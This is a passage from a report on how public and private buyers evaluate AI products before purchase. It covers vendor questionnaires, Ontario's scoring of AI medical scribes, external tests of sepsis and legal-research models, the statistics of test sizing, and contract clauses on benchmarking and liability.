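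A small lead is much weaker evidence that one model is better than another. The top two models on the office-work leaderboard in Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* score 75.5% and 73.5%, with error margins of nearly five points each, so the two-point lead is not a good reason for the insurer to pay extra.

A benchmark score shows, at most, how often a model succeeded on the benchmark's tasks with a particular prompt, software and budget, so a buyer can't infer a product's error rate from it. A vendor should be able to say whether its product uses the same model and settings. An insurer that wants to know how many of its own summaries would omit an injury needs a test set of its own files.

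## What procurement asks of vendors and how it scores the answers

In a formal purchase, the buyer usually starts by sending out a questionnaire, which vendors return with documents such as security reports and test results. Evaluators score the responses under several headings, and the buyer approves the vendors with enough points. Some answers come with evidence that an outsider has checked. The rest are self-attestation, a vendor's own declaration that it meets a requirement.

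An insurer shopping for a summary tool could use this process to ask vendors about any kind of claim they make. The best evidence of accuracy a vendor can offer at this stage is a result from someone else's files, with enough detail for the insurer to judge how similar those files are to its own.

### What vendors write on the form

The GovAI Coalition, an alliance of more than 600 American public bodies, has a standard questionnaire for vendors called the AI FactSheet. Its 23 open-ended questions cover topics such as the system's purpose, training data and performance. Vendors must complete one to join the coalition, which keeps a public registry of completed forms. The coalition's reviewers mostly check that the forms are complete, so each government has to judge the quality of the answers itself.

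*Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) draws on 39 completed forms and interviews with 19 people, nine from vendors and ten from public agencies. Two of the researchers graded the answers from 1 to 3 for how much they disclosed. Vendors were most open about what their product is for, with 16 forms getting the top grade on that question. On training data, 22 forms got the lowest grade. One vendor wrote only that its data was "collected with proprietary methods".

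Of the 39 forms, 21 contained no performance results. Eighteen of those mentioned some measure of performance but included no number. Other vendors gave a number, such as "90% response accuracy based on internal testing", without describing the test behind it. None of the reported evaluations used a public dataset.

The lack of public datasets makes it hard to compare vendors, but missing detail about vendors' own tests is probably a bigger problem. A city could learn more from a private test on a similar city's permit applications than from any public benchmark, if the vendor described the applications and how it marked the answers. Without that description, the city can't tell whether a score of 90% is good.

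Some vendors answered the performance question with a business result. One reported a 70 to 90% cut in report-writing time. Buyers would want to know that too, but a tool can save time and still make more mistakes than the person it helps.

These vendors had chosen to deal with a coalition that promotes AI governance, so vendors elsewhere may well disclose less. The grades also involve some judgement, because the researchers had to match a general scoring guide to the coalition's questions. The count of forms without results depends much less on judgement.

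### Why vendors say so little

Vendors told Kuehnert and colleagues that they worried about competitors seeing what they disclosed. American public records laws can force an agency to release what a vendor sends it, and some vendors regard their prompts and methods as their main advantage. Many also build on another company's model and don't know what data it was trained on. Other vendors saw the registry as a marketplace and filled in the form to attract customers. Some buyers encouraged this, including one city official who cared only whether a product solved the problem, not how it worked.

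These reasons better explain why vendors don't disclose methods and training data than why they don't disclose results. A vendor can publish an error rate without revealing its prompts, and it can test a product built on GPT without knowing how OpenAI trained GPT. Some vendors may withhold results out of legal caution, since they might have to substantiate any figure they publish, as Workado found. Others may never have run a proper test. The researchers chose not to infer motives from the forms, so their study doesn't show how common each explanation is.

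Kuehnert and colleagues still think the form is useful, mainly for starting a conversation. When a vendor wrote that results would "totally depend on the use case", a city could describe its use case and ask for results from a similar one. Another vendor said it controlled bias through mandatory human review, so a city could ask who the reviewers are and what they check. One official recalled a vendor that gave an imperfect answer because it trusted the agency not to use the form to trap it.

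This seems plausible, but the evidence comes from interviews with people already active in the coalition. The researchers didn't follow purchases to see how often a conversation produced the missing test results. A conversation also requires an official who knows what to ask, and both vendors and agencies said that agencies may lack the expertise. The researchers advise the coalition not to base a quality certification on the forms alone, and they expect governments to need audits, pilots or tests as well.

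There is less evidence about private companies, which seldom publish their scorecards and have no public auditor to examine them. Public records laws don't cover a company's correspondence as they do a city's, so a company can sign a confidentiality agreement and ask for the full test report. The survey published by Fortune suggests that staff may not have time to read it.

### How Ontario scored AI note-takers

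An AI scribe is software that records a conversation between a doctor and a patient and drafts the medical note. Supply Ontario, the Canadian province's procurement agency, made a list of approved scribes for health-care providers, who can still buy others. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) describes in unusual detail how 20 vendors got onto that list.

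In the first stage, vendors attested that their systems met requirements such as having security controls and producing comprehensive notes. In the second, evaluators scored each bid out of 530 points, and a vendor needed 371 to pass.

| What evaluators scored | Maximum points | Average of the 20 approved vendors |
|---|---|---|
| Presence in Ontario | 159 | 136 |
| Privacy and legal controls, including 10 points for bias controls | 130 | 89 |
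| Security, including 30 points for risk assessments and outside audit reports | 93 | 55 |
| Acceptance of the standard contract | 53 | 47 |
| Clinical format of the notes | 47 | 43 |
| Interface, training and price | 28 | 23 |
| Accuracy of the notes | 20 | 12 |
| Total | 530 | 405 |

Accuracy was worth 4% of the points. Presence in Ontario, which covered things like ownership, local partnerships and the location of the headquarters, was worth 30%.

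No criterion had a minimum score. A vendor could get zero for accuracy (20 points), bias controls (10) and general security controls (63) and still score 437 out of 530, above the pass mark of 371. If it also got zero for risk assessments and outside audit reports, it could still score 407. A vendor with no presence in Ontario would lose 159 points, so it could pass only with a perfect score on everything else.

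These are extreme cases, and perhaps no approved vendor came close to them. But the average approved vendor scored 34 points above the passing mark, so it would still have passed without its 12 accuracy points.

The auditors recommended giving more weight to security, privacy, bias and accuracy. Supply Ontario disagreed, arguing that the mandatory and scored criteria together gave these matters enough weight. This is reasonable in principle, since a mandatory requirement can exclude a vendor whatever its score. But here vendors met the mandatory requirements by saying that they did, so a requirement for comprehensive notes would have excluded only vendors that said their notes weren't comprehensive.

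Supply Ontario agreed to set minimum scores in future, which should help more than changing the weights. The pass mark was 70% of the points, so even if accuracy had been worth 20%, a vendor could have scored zero on it and still passed.

### What the approved scribes got wrong

Supply Ontario gave all the vendors the same two recordings of simulated consultations. Medical professionals then judged whether the resulting notes were accurate and complete, and found errors in the notes of all 20 vendors that were later approved.

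Nine of the 20 systems invented content, for example writing that there were "no masses found" or that the patient was anxious when nobody in the recording had discussed it. Twelve recorded a different drug from the one the doctor prescribed. Seventeen missed key details about a patient's mental health in at least one of the two notes, and six did so in both. Two recordings are too few to estimate a system's error rate, but they were enough to show that serious errors were common among these products. The evaluators knew about the errors when they scored the bids, but too few points were at stake to affect the outcome much.

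The systems may have performed worse than the submitted notes suggest. Vendors processed the recordings on their own premises and sent in the notes with a signed statement that they had not edited them. A vendor could have run each recording several times and submitted the best note, arguably without editing anything. If a system writes an acceptable note half the time, four tries give it a 94% chance of at least one (1 − 0.5⁴). The auditors report that nothing would have stopped a vendor from doing this, but not that any vendor did. They recommended mandatory live demonstrations. Supply Ontario accepted the recommendation but promised only to "consider the use of" them.

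### Missing documents and unread ones

Bidders also had to submit security documents or say when they would. Eleven of the 20 approved vendors submitted no outside security audit or certificate, and five submitted no assessments of security threats and privacy risks. All of them declared that they kept the necessary documents. Evaluators likewise accepted the vendors' word that patient data stayed in Canada. Vendors had to describe their controls for bias but did not have to show test results.

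When vendors did submit a security audit, evaluators checked whether it arrived on time and whether it noted any exceptions, but not whether it covered risks specific to AI.

The same audit describes a clearer example, a face-recognition service meant to let Ontarians prove their identity online. The vendor's 2022 test report said that its sample of 214 people was "too small", and the sample wasn't diverse enough to represent the population. A demographic group that made up 5% of the sample would have had about 11 people. Even if the system wrongly rejected none of them, it could plausibly wrongly reject more than 20% of that group in the wider population. According to the auditors, the responsible ministry had the report but did not do enough about the gaps. The ministry has since told them that the rollout includes testing with more diverse users and an option to prove identity in person.

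Official approval can make a vendor's unverified claims look more reliable than they are. Two Ontario doctors who use AI scribes write in Healthy Debate's *If AI scribes were the test run* that physicians were assured that approved products met "provincial requirements for clinical functions, privacy, and secure data storage". A doctor would reasonably assume from this that somebody had checked the products. The two doctors consider the reliance on vendors' self-reports a more important finding than the invented content that made the headlines. They also cite the Investigative Journalism Foundation's report that one approved vendor had used testimonials from doctors who don't exist.

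The Auditor General presented the findings to a working group of Canadian health-sector leaders, which took a calmer view. In the C.D. Howe Institute's *Scaling Up* (2026), the group calls the inaccuracies a manageable risk, provided that "procurement discipline and human review are in place". It adds that the findings apply to products in use up to the summer of 2025, and that the tools change quickly. Several members work for medical technology companies, which have an interest in faster adoption, though others come from public bodies.

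Human review should work better here than in many other uses of AI, because the doctor was in the room and may well notice the wrong drug. An adjuster reading a claims summary may never have seen the file. A missing detail is harder for the doctor to notice, especially at the end of a long day. Ontario's guidelines told doctors to review the notes, but the software did not have to make them confirm that they had.

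The auditors found the group's other condition, procurement discipline, lacking, but it seems achievable. Canada Health Infoway, which promotes digital health care nationally, later ran a programme offering up to 10,000 clinicians a funded AI scribe for a year. Its outside advisers set the requirements and took part in vendor tests and live demonstrations. They did this once for the whole country, so the provinces did not each have to repeat the work.

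### What American rules require of public buyers

Ho and colleagues describe two memos that the US Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued in April 2025, telling federal agencies how to buy and use AI. The first, M-25-21, covers the use of AI. Its strictest rules apply to "high-impact" systems, a category that replaced earlier ones for AI affecting people's rights or safety. Before deploying such a system, an agency must test it in realistic conditions, write an assessment of its purpose, expected benefits, risks and data, and have an independent reviewer within the agency look for gaps. After deployment, the agency must keep monitoring the system.

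The second memo, M-25-22, covers purchases. According to the OECD's *OMB AI Acquisition Guidance (M-25-22)* (2026), it replaced a memo from the Biden administration and added a preference for American AI. Agencies must make sure their contracts let them do the required testing. The memo also calls for plans that define measurable outcomes and actively involve officials in checking them.

As written, these rules avoid Ontario's main mistake, because an agency can't replace its own test of a high-impact system with the vendor's declaration. How well they work in practice depends a lot on who carries them out. Ho and colleagues consider the federal rules better than what private companies usually do, but they see independence and funding as unsolved problems. An internal reviewer may be reluctant to delay a project that the agency's leaders want.

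In December 2025, a third memo, OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, added requirements for language models. According to GovCIO Media's *White House Releases New Guidance Expanding Federal AI Oversight*, agencies must ask vendors for documents on how they trained the model and reduced its risks, and for the model's scores on accuracy and bias benchmarks. The memo gave agencies until March 2026 to update their policies, and it expires after two years. It doesn't apply to models that an agency gets under a free, open-source licence, although OMB still expects some checks on those.

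Many vendors left the performance question on the FactSheet blank. Requiring scores prevents that, though the scores may describe only the underlying model. Kuehnert and colleagues leave open whether mandatory disclosure makes companies more forthcoming or encourages them to write as little as the rule allows.

The newest federal rule is a standard contract clause from the General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges contracts that many agencies use. The clause took effect on 19 October 2026 and overrides a vendor's standard terms where they conflict. *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, explains that the clause covers chatbots, AI agents and office software in which a language model is a material feature, if the model handles government data. GSA still has to put the clause through formal rulemaking, with a public comment period.

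Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, quotes a clause requiring the contractor to use "reasonable efforts" to make the model prioritise accuracy and acknowledge uncertainty. Because this requires only effort, a contractor could comply even if its product made many errors. The clause is stricter about changes, giving the contractor seven days to report a material change that makes outputs less accurate. Zava (2026), in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, notes that the seven days start when the contractor identifies the change, so a contractor can avoid reporting problems by not looking for them.

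The clause also reserves the government's right to run its own automated assessments of the model. But it still allows some self-attestation, because a contractor can show that it complies partly through attestations from its subcontractors, and those subcontractors may include the company that supplies the model.

### Rules in Britain and the European Union

NHS England issued guidance on AI scribes in April 2025. As the Auditor General of Ontario describes it, hospitals and doctors should use only scribes registered with the medicines regulator as Class I medical devices, and vendors must meet clinical requirements meant to establish accuracy. This is firmer than Ontario's approach, but it still involves self-attestation, because Class I is the lowest-risk class and manufacturers of most Class I devices declare their own compliance.

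England takes a slower route with some diagnostic products, such as systems that help prioritise scans. The C.D. Howe Institute describes a scheme called AI Airlock, in which regulators and companies work out safety controls together. Qualifying products then go through provisional clinical use and monitoring before they enter a national purchasing framework. Buyers should therefore have some evidence from real use before they choose, but they also wait longer for products that work.

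The European Union's AI Act puts more of the burden on vendors. Providers of high-risk systems, which include hiring tools, will have to produce technical documentation, manage risks and monitor their products after sale. *Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) reports that lawmakers agreed in May 2026 to postpone the compliance deadline to 2 December 2027.

Her study describes a public buyer, Barcelona's employment agency, that uses a commercial platform called TalentClue to find candidates for local employers. The vendor did not tell the agency or the auditors how the platform matches and ranks people, or whether it had ever tested the results for fairness. The platform kept no record of the candidates that a search left out.

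Galdón-Clavell, whose firm Eticas sells such audits, worked instead from about 497,000 entries in the agency's own records from 2017 to 2022. Men and women did about equally well overall, but for jobs with mid-range salaries, women reached the shortlist at 79% of the men's rate. It is unclear from the records how much of that gap came from the platform, because the agency's staff chose the search terms and picked the final candidates.

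## How to test an AI system before buying it

An insurer that wants to know how often an AI tool will summarize its files incorrectly has to test the tool on some of those files. Companies seldom publish such tests, but researchers have published several external validations, in which someone other than the maker tests a system on data the maker did not choose. Some of the most careful ones cover AI legal research tools and a model that warns hospitals about sepsis. The vendors disputed the early results, mostly objecting to testing choices that an insurer would also have to make.

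### Deciding what counts as an error

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, which makes electronic health records, sells hospitals a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis and alerts staff when the score passes a threshold. Hundreds of US hospitals were using it when *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) checked the model's scores against the records of 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan.

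Researchers measured the Epic Sepsis Model's area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a patient who develops sepsis gets a higher score than one who doesn't. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The model scored 0.63, substantially worse than Epic had reported. At a threshold within Epic's recommended range, it missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases and still raised alerts on 18% of patients, according to Jercich in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*.

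Epic had defined sepsis using billing codes, while the researchers used clinical criteria. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that billing codes are imprecise and don't capture what matters to hospitals and patients. An insurer could likewise count every injury missing from a summary as an error, or only those that would have changed the payment. It should write down its definition before anyone sees the tool's output, because people who like a tool will be tempted to excuse its mistakes.

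Epic also objected to the threshold, arguing that a low one suits a team that wants to check many patients and that a higher one would spare doctors and nurses false alarms. This is true, but a higher threshold would have missed even more cases than the two-thirds missed at this one. Epic added that the model would probably have identified 183 patients who might otherwise have been missed. They account for about 7% of the stays with sepsis, and finding them required alerts on roughly 6,900 stays. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much an alert burdens staff and how much harm a missed case does, so a buyer needs at least a rough estimate of both.

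A test that counts only false statements as errors gives a better score to a system that leaves things out. The American group States United asked ChatGPT and Google's AI common voter questions for its study *AI and Elections*. CyberScoop reports that in 2026 both systems' error rates had fallen to zero in three states, but ChatGPT's lists of candidates for governor were incomplete 88.9% of the time.

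### Testing tools sold as free of hallucinations

LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations" for its research tool, Lexis+ AI, and Thomson Reuters made similar promises for its tools. These tools search a legal database and give the results to a language model, which writes the answer. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) tested three of them on 202 legal questions. They registered the questions publicly beforehand, so they couldn't later choose the ones that made the tools look bad.

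The researchers counted an answer as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that didn't support it, and as incomplete if the tool declined to answer or gave no sources for its main points. LexisNexis's promise could be true in a narrower sense, since its links led to real documents. But when the researchers asked about a made-up judge's notable opinions, Lexis+ AI offered a real case by someone else.

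| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, leaving out incomplete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research (Thomson Reuters) | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI (Thomson Reuters) | 20% | 62% | 17% | 46% |

Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated no more often than Lexis+ AI overall, but only because it gave so few complete answers. With 202 questions, a rate of 17% has a confidence interval of about 12% to 23%, and a rate of 33% has one of about 27% to 40%. The gap between Westlaw and Lexis+ AI is therefore unlikely to be due to chance.

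The first version of the study didn't include Westlaw's tool. LawSites' *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding That AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024) reports that Thomson Reuters complained that the researchers had used Ask Practical Law AI for a job it wasn't meant for. The researchers had asked for access to the Westlaw tool three times, and the company had refused. It gave them access after they published, and the tool hallucinated about twice as often as the other two.

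Mike Dahn, the head of Westlaw product management, replied on a Thomson Reuters blog that the tool was about 90% accurate in internal tests that reflected how customers use it. He suggested that the study included types of questions the company rarely or never saw. LexisNexis told the trade publication Law360 Pulse that the researchers hadn't contacted it beforehand and that its own research had found a lower hallucination rate.

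The objection about question types has some merit. Of the 202 questions, 22 rested on a false premise and 30 asked for simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion. But the tools did best on the false-premise questions, and they still hallucinated often on ordinary research questions. Dahn's post also omits the questions behind the 90%. A law firm could settle the matter for itself by testing the tool on a sample of questions its lawyers asked last month.

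### Choosing the files and fixing the answers

An insurer should draw test files at random from its recent work, since a manager asked to pick typical files will probably pick tidy ones. But a random sample contains few rare cases. If 1% of files are handwritten, a sample of 250 will contain two or three on average and has an 8% chance of containing none (0.99²⁵⁰).

The insurer can add extra handwritten files to its test, as long as it then weights the results by how common each type of file is in its actual work. Suppose it tests 200 typed files and 50 handwritten ones, and the tool makes errors on 4 of the typed and 20 of the handwritten. The error rate across the whole test is 9.6%. In the insurer's actual work, where 99% of files are typed, it would be about 2.4% (0.99 × 2% + 0.01 × 40%). The 40% error rate on handwritten files is also useful, because the insurer could choose to process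 those files without the tool.

Next, experts have to write down the correct answers. For a summary, two adjusters can each list the facts it must contain and then reconcile their lists. They should do this before seeing the tool's summary, which might influence them.

Existing records are a cheaper source of correct answers to test against, but they contain mistakes. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026), a later study of Epic's model, counted a patient as septic only if staff had ordered cultures and given antibiotics. If the model flagged a septic patient whom nobody treated, the study would have recorded a false alarm. Similarly, an insurer that tests a tool against adjusters' old notes would mark it wrong for finding an injury the adjusters missed.

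Even a carefully written test needs checking. For *VLAIR* (2025), a study of legal research tools, several law firms gave the testing company Vals AI 200 questions with model answers. The company later found that two questions named the wrong jurisdiction. It reran one but had to drop the other because the vendors had already closed Vals AI's access. An insurer should keep its trial account open until the grading is finished.

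The vendor shouldn't see the test files in advance, because it could adjust the product to them, perhaps without meaning to cheat. If the vendor needs examples to set up the product, the insurer can give it other files. Similarly, the hospitals in the 2026 sepsis study tuned the model on past patients and tested it on later ones. A hosted product sends every test file to the vendor's servers, so the files stay secret only until the first run. The insurer can still withhold the answers and save some files for a second test.

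### How many files a test needs

A tool that makes errors on 20% of files has a 64% chance of getting through a two-file test with no errors (0.8²). Ontario's test of AI scribes used only two recordings. A buyer would need to test 14 files to bring the chance of seeing no errors below 5% (0.8¹⁴ ≈ 4.4%).

Even a larger test with no errors leaves some doubt. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no errors in *n* files is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives an upper limit of about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The same limit applied to Pieces' hallucination rate. The true rate could plausibly be as high as 6% after 50 files without an error, and 1% after 300.

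Most tools will make some errors, and the insurer then needs to know whether the rate is low enough. Suppose it would reject a tool that is 95% accurate, and the vendor claims 98%. The insurer accepts a 5% risk of approving a tool that is really at 95%, and a 20% risk of rejecting one that is really at 98%. The normal curve translates these risks into the factors 1.645 and 0.842, and the required number of files is about

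((1.645 × √(0.95 × 0.05) + 0.842 × √(0.98 × 0.02)) / 0.03)² ≈ 252.

The insurer has to set the limit as a whole number of errors. If it approves a tool with at most six errors in 250 files, a tool that is 95% accurate will pass about 3% of the time, and one that is 98% accurate about 76% of the time. Allowing a seventh error raises these chances to 6.5% and 87%. The insurer should choose the limit before the test, because otherwise a vendor whose tool makes seven errors will have good reason to dispute a rejection.

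Comparing two tools takes more work. The insurer would need about 460 results from each to detect the same gap between them at the same risks. It could need fewer if it ran both on the same files and the tools tended to fail on the same ones.

These calculations assume that the results are independent. Twenty statements from one badly scanned file aren't 20 independent tests, so the insurer should count files rather than statements. Running 250 files three times still gives only 250 cases. Repeats reduce the effect of random variation in the output, which is why Vals AI submitted each question at least three times, but they don't show how the system would handle files outside the sample.

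### When most alarms are false

Some tools look for rare cases, such as claims where another party should pay part of the bill. Suppose 2% of files are cases like this, and a tool flags 90% of them (its sensitivity) and leaves 90% of the other files unflagged (its specificity). In 1,000 files, it would flag 18 of the 20 rare cases and 98 of the 980 other files, so only 18 of its 116 flags, or about 16%, would be correct.

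The tool may still be a bargain. If checking a flag costs $20 and each case found recovers $3,000, the insurer spends $2,320 on checks to recover $54,000. False alarms are more harmful in a hospital, because staff who see too many may stop paying attention to the alerts.

Epic released a revised sepsis model in 2022. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) evaluated it on 31,951 patient stays at three hospitals near Boston. Sepsis occurred in 3.3% of the stays. The model had a sensitivity of 62% and a specificity of 87.6%, but because sepsis was uncommon, only 14.5% of its alarms were right, or about six false alarms for every true one.

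These figures count each hospital stay once, but the model produces a new score every 15 minutes. When the researchers judged individual predictions by whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the AUC fell from 0.86 to 0.62, and only about 4% of alarms were correct. Hospitals often mute repeat alerts for a few hours to reduce the burden on staff. When the researchers simulated this, the AUC fell to 0.53, close to random guessing, probably because early false alarms muted later correct ones.

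A vendor could honestly advertise the 0.86, which measures whether the model ever flags the right patients. But a nurse deciding whether to act on an alert needs to know how often alerts are right. A buyer should count results in the unit its staff will deal with, which in this case is the alert.

### Running the finished product

Many vendors offer a developer interface (API) that lets a program send hundreds of files to a system automatically. This makes testing much easier, but the results may differ from what staff see in the finished product, which can have its own instructions, search filters and safeguards.

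Magesh and colleagues pasted every question into the legal tools' own chat windows, which took longer but tested what lawyers use. Vals AI used APIs for all but one product. It asked no follow-up questions, used none of the products' special workflows and told each tool which jurisdiction to search. Leaving out the workflows probably made the tools look worse than they are in practice, while naming the jurisdiction may have made them look better.

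Outside researchers often can't choose how they test. Barriers to data access greatly restricted AlgorithmWatch's 2024 study, *Large Language Models Continue To Be Unreliable Concerning Elections*, in its work on chatbots other than Microsoft's Copilot. A prospective customer has more leverage and can ask for a trial of the real product. It could run 50 files through both the product and the API, then use the API for the remaining files if the results match.

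The alarm threshold also matters. The 2026 study by Wong and colleagues covered 227,091 hospital visits and stays at four US health systems and found AUCs from 0.82 to 0.92 for Epic's revised sepsis model. Epic's own tests had given 0.83 to 0.86, so this external validation supported the vendor's figure. But the threshold needed to catch 60% of sepsis cases ranged from 14 to 37 on a scale of 0 to 100. A hospital that copied another's threshold could get far more alarms than it expected or miss many more patients.

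The 60% figure also excludes some patients. On Epic's advice, the researchers ignored scores from the first hour of care if no blood count was available, and excluded patients who developed sepsis in that time. At Michigan this removed 30% of sepsis cases. If the hospital counted those cases as missed, the model would have caught about 42% of cases (0.6 × 0.7). The exclusion may be sensible for judging the model, but a hospital is responsible for those patients too.

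The Boston hospitals ran the model silently, recording its scores without showing them to staff. A silent run uses live data and the buyer's own systems without putting anyone at risk. It also prevents alerts from biasing the results, because doctors who see an alert may order the tests that later count as signs of sepsis. An insurer could do the same by having the tool summarise incoming files while adjusters work as usual.

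### Blind grading and a fair comparison

Graders should not know which tool produced an answer, or whether a person wrote it. Vals AI removed identifying details, had at least two lawyers or law librarians score each answer, and sent every score of zero to a third reviewer. AI judges, models that grade the outputs of other systems, are cheaper but make errors of their own.

Experts sometimes grade the same answer differently, even when they follow written rules. In the study by Magesh and colleagues, another grader independently rescored 48 answers and gave the same final label to 85.4% of them. With that much disagreement, a three-point gap between two tools might depend on who graded which answers. Having the same people grade both tools on the same files reduces this problem.

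The insurer also needs to know how well its adjusters do without the tool. Vals AI asked lawyers to answer the same questions as the AI products, without using generative AI. The lawyers scored 69% on a measure that combined accuracy, sources and presentation, while the products scored 74% to 78%. A law firm that saw only the products' scores might have dismissed 78% as too low.

That comparison has weaknesses. The lawyers wrote shorter answers, which lost points when they left out parts of the model answer, although a client might have preferred them. The lawyers also did better than the AI products on four of the ten types of question. A firm that mostly handles those four types could reasonably conclude that lawyers do better on its work, despite the overall score.

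### Costs, enthusiasts and the next release

If an expert needs an hour to read a file and list its important facts, two experts who each read 250 files will need 500 hours in total, before anyone grades a summary. Few small companies can spare that much time. Buyers can instead start with about 30 files and save the large test for a finalist. The small test will expose a tool with a 20% error rate almost every time, but a tool with a 5% error rate has a 21% chance of getting through 30 files without an error (0.95³⁰), so the small test can't replace the large one.

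Many buyers run a pilot instead, in which volunteers use the tool for a few months and report what they think. Volunteers tend to be enthusiasts, and they choose which work to give the tool. Dahn writes that customers who tried Westlaw's tool before its release were "extraordinarily positive even when they found inaccuracies themselves". The tool may have saved them time, but their satisfaction was poor evidence of its accuracy. A pilot is more informative if the insurer includes sceptical staff and assigns the files at random.

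Published tests could spare buyers some of this expense, but vendors influence what gets published. Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI’s benchmarking report for legal research is out* points out that the market leaders were all missing from Vals AI's study. Vals AI lets vendors withdraw before publication, and at least one major vendor took part and then kept its results private, according to Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025). At least one participant is also a Vals AI customer. The published scores probably make the field look somewhat better than it is.

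Test results also go out of date when vendors release new versions. LexisNexis released a second version of its tool soon after Magesh and colleagues finished testing the first. LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* notes that their study doesn't cover the companies' newer products, Protégé and CoCounsel. The 2025 study by Vals AI doesn't cover them either, so a law firm can't use either study to learn how often these products hallucinate.

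Old products can also stay in use long after a better version exists. Epic's revised model beat the original at all four health systems in the 2026 study, but more than 100 organisations were still using the original in August 2025. Each could run both versions on its own past patients' records. An insurer that keeps its test files, answers and grading rules can repeat its test when the vendor announces a new version, for much less than the first test cost.

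## Contract terms on testing, payment and remedies

Ho and colleagues recount that an AI startup offered a prominent law school an early licence for its new product. The draft barred the school from any "test or review" of the system, although the school had its own experts in AI governance. Last-minute negotiations removed the restriction. The vendor may have included it in every contract without much thought, or the school may have had more bargaining power than it realised.

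Dulleck and Kerschbamer argue that sellers of goods that customers can't judge may still act honestly if customers can verify what they receive or hold the seller liable. A contract can strengthen or weaken both safeguards.

### Bans on testing and publishing

Contract clauses that forbid customers to publish test results are older than language models. In 1982 David DeWitt, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, and two colleagues compared the speed of several databases, and Oracle's did badly. *DB Test Pioneer Makes History* (Dyck, 2002) quotes DeWitt as recalling that Oracle's chief executive phoned his head of department and told him to fire DeWitt. The university kept him, but many database vendors began to add these bans, now called DeWitt clauses, to their contracts. Databricks (2021), a data company that dropped its own ban, says the clauses are a main reason published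 comparisons often don't name the databases.

*Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (Davidson, Muir and colleagues, 2026) compares the terms of five large AI providers from a researcher's point of view and finds that they differ substantially in strictness.

xAI's *Terms of Service* (2026) for businesses, dated May, forbade customers to use any tools to "benchmark" its services, which include the Grok models. Read literally, this would stop an insurer from sending 250 test files through the system with a script. The October version, SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* (2026), comes from xAI's successor and no longer contains that wording, though it also binds customers to a separate acceptable use policy.

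The October terms make "performance information relating to the Services" the vendor's confidential information. An insurer could show it to a consultant who has signed a confidentiality agreement, but not to another insurer. It is debatable whether this covers the insurer's own test results. The contract exempts information that a customer develops independently without using anything confidential, but the service itself counts as confidential. Publishing the results would be risky, because the contract's cap on damages doesn't apply to breaches of confidentiality.

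Google Cloud lets customers test its services and publish the results if they disclose everything needed to repeat the test and let Google test their own public products in return. The first condition helps readers detect whether a rival set up a product badly to make it look slow or inaccurate. But a customer, such as an insurer, needs Google's permission to have a testing firm or any other third party do the testing.

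Neither Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* nor OpenAI's services agreement of May 2025 bans testing. Both make the customer responsible for judging whether the outputs suit its purpose, which would be hard without testing. Both also restrict using the service to develop competing AI. TechTarget's *Business vs provider AI software restrictions to know* lists benchmarking among the activities such restrictions can cover, so a cautious buyer would ask for written permission to test. Some smaller vendors explicitly restrict the publication of benchmarks. *Prohibition on Publishing Benchmarks*, from ConductAtlas, an automated tracker of online terms, records such a clause at the video-generation company Luma AI.

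Vendors may have trouble enforcing these restrictions. In *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, Henderson and Lemley (2025) question whether AI companies' terms mean much in practice, since users regularly break them. They focus mainly on terms against misuse and competing models. An insurer that relies on a tool every day still has good reason to comply, because the vendor could suspend its account.

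A ban on publishing test results harms later buyers more than the buyer that ran the test. If ten insurers each spend 500 hours of expert time testing the same tool, nine of them are largely repeating work that the first could have shared.

### Promises of uptime and promises of quality

Cloud vendors commonly guarantee uptime, the share of time a service responds. A 99.9% guarantee allows about 43 minutes of downtime in a 30-day month. A vendor that misses the target usually owes a service credit, a discount on the bill. Either side can easily check uptime with a program that sends a request every minute. But uptime doesn't measure whether the responses are correct, so a tool could have perfect uptime even if every summary it returned was wrong.

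Standard terms rarely guarantee the quality of the output. OpenAI and SpaceXSI promise that their services will perform materially as their documentation describes, but not that the outputs will be accurate. Anthropic expressly disclaims accuracy. If SpaceXSI's service doesn't match its documentation, SpaceXSI can try to fix the fault or, if that is impractical, let the customer end the subscription and refund the unused part. This warranty doesn't cover faults that result from the output.

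All three companies also cap most of their liability at 12 months' fees. Suppose an insurer pays $100,000 a year for its summary tool under similar terms, and a fact missing from a summary leads it to overpay a claim by $300,000. Even if it recovered the full $100,000, it would still lose $200,000. It would probably recover nothing, because such contracts also exclude indirect losses or losses caused by outputs.

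Two counts suggest that these terms are typical. ConductAtlas' *No warranty that Services will meet Customer requirements* reports such clauses on 292 of the 352 platforms it tracks (83%). The other platforms don't necessarily guarantee quality, since their terms may not mention it. *Terms of (Ab)Use* (2026), by the research group AIAL, examined the consumer terms of six AI services, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and found no assurance of quality in any of them. Large buyers often negotiate their own contracts, which are seldom public, so neither count shows how often vendors agree to stronger terms when a valuable customer insists.

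### Vendors' reasons and buyers' replies

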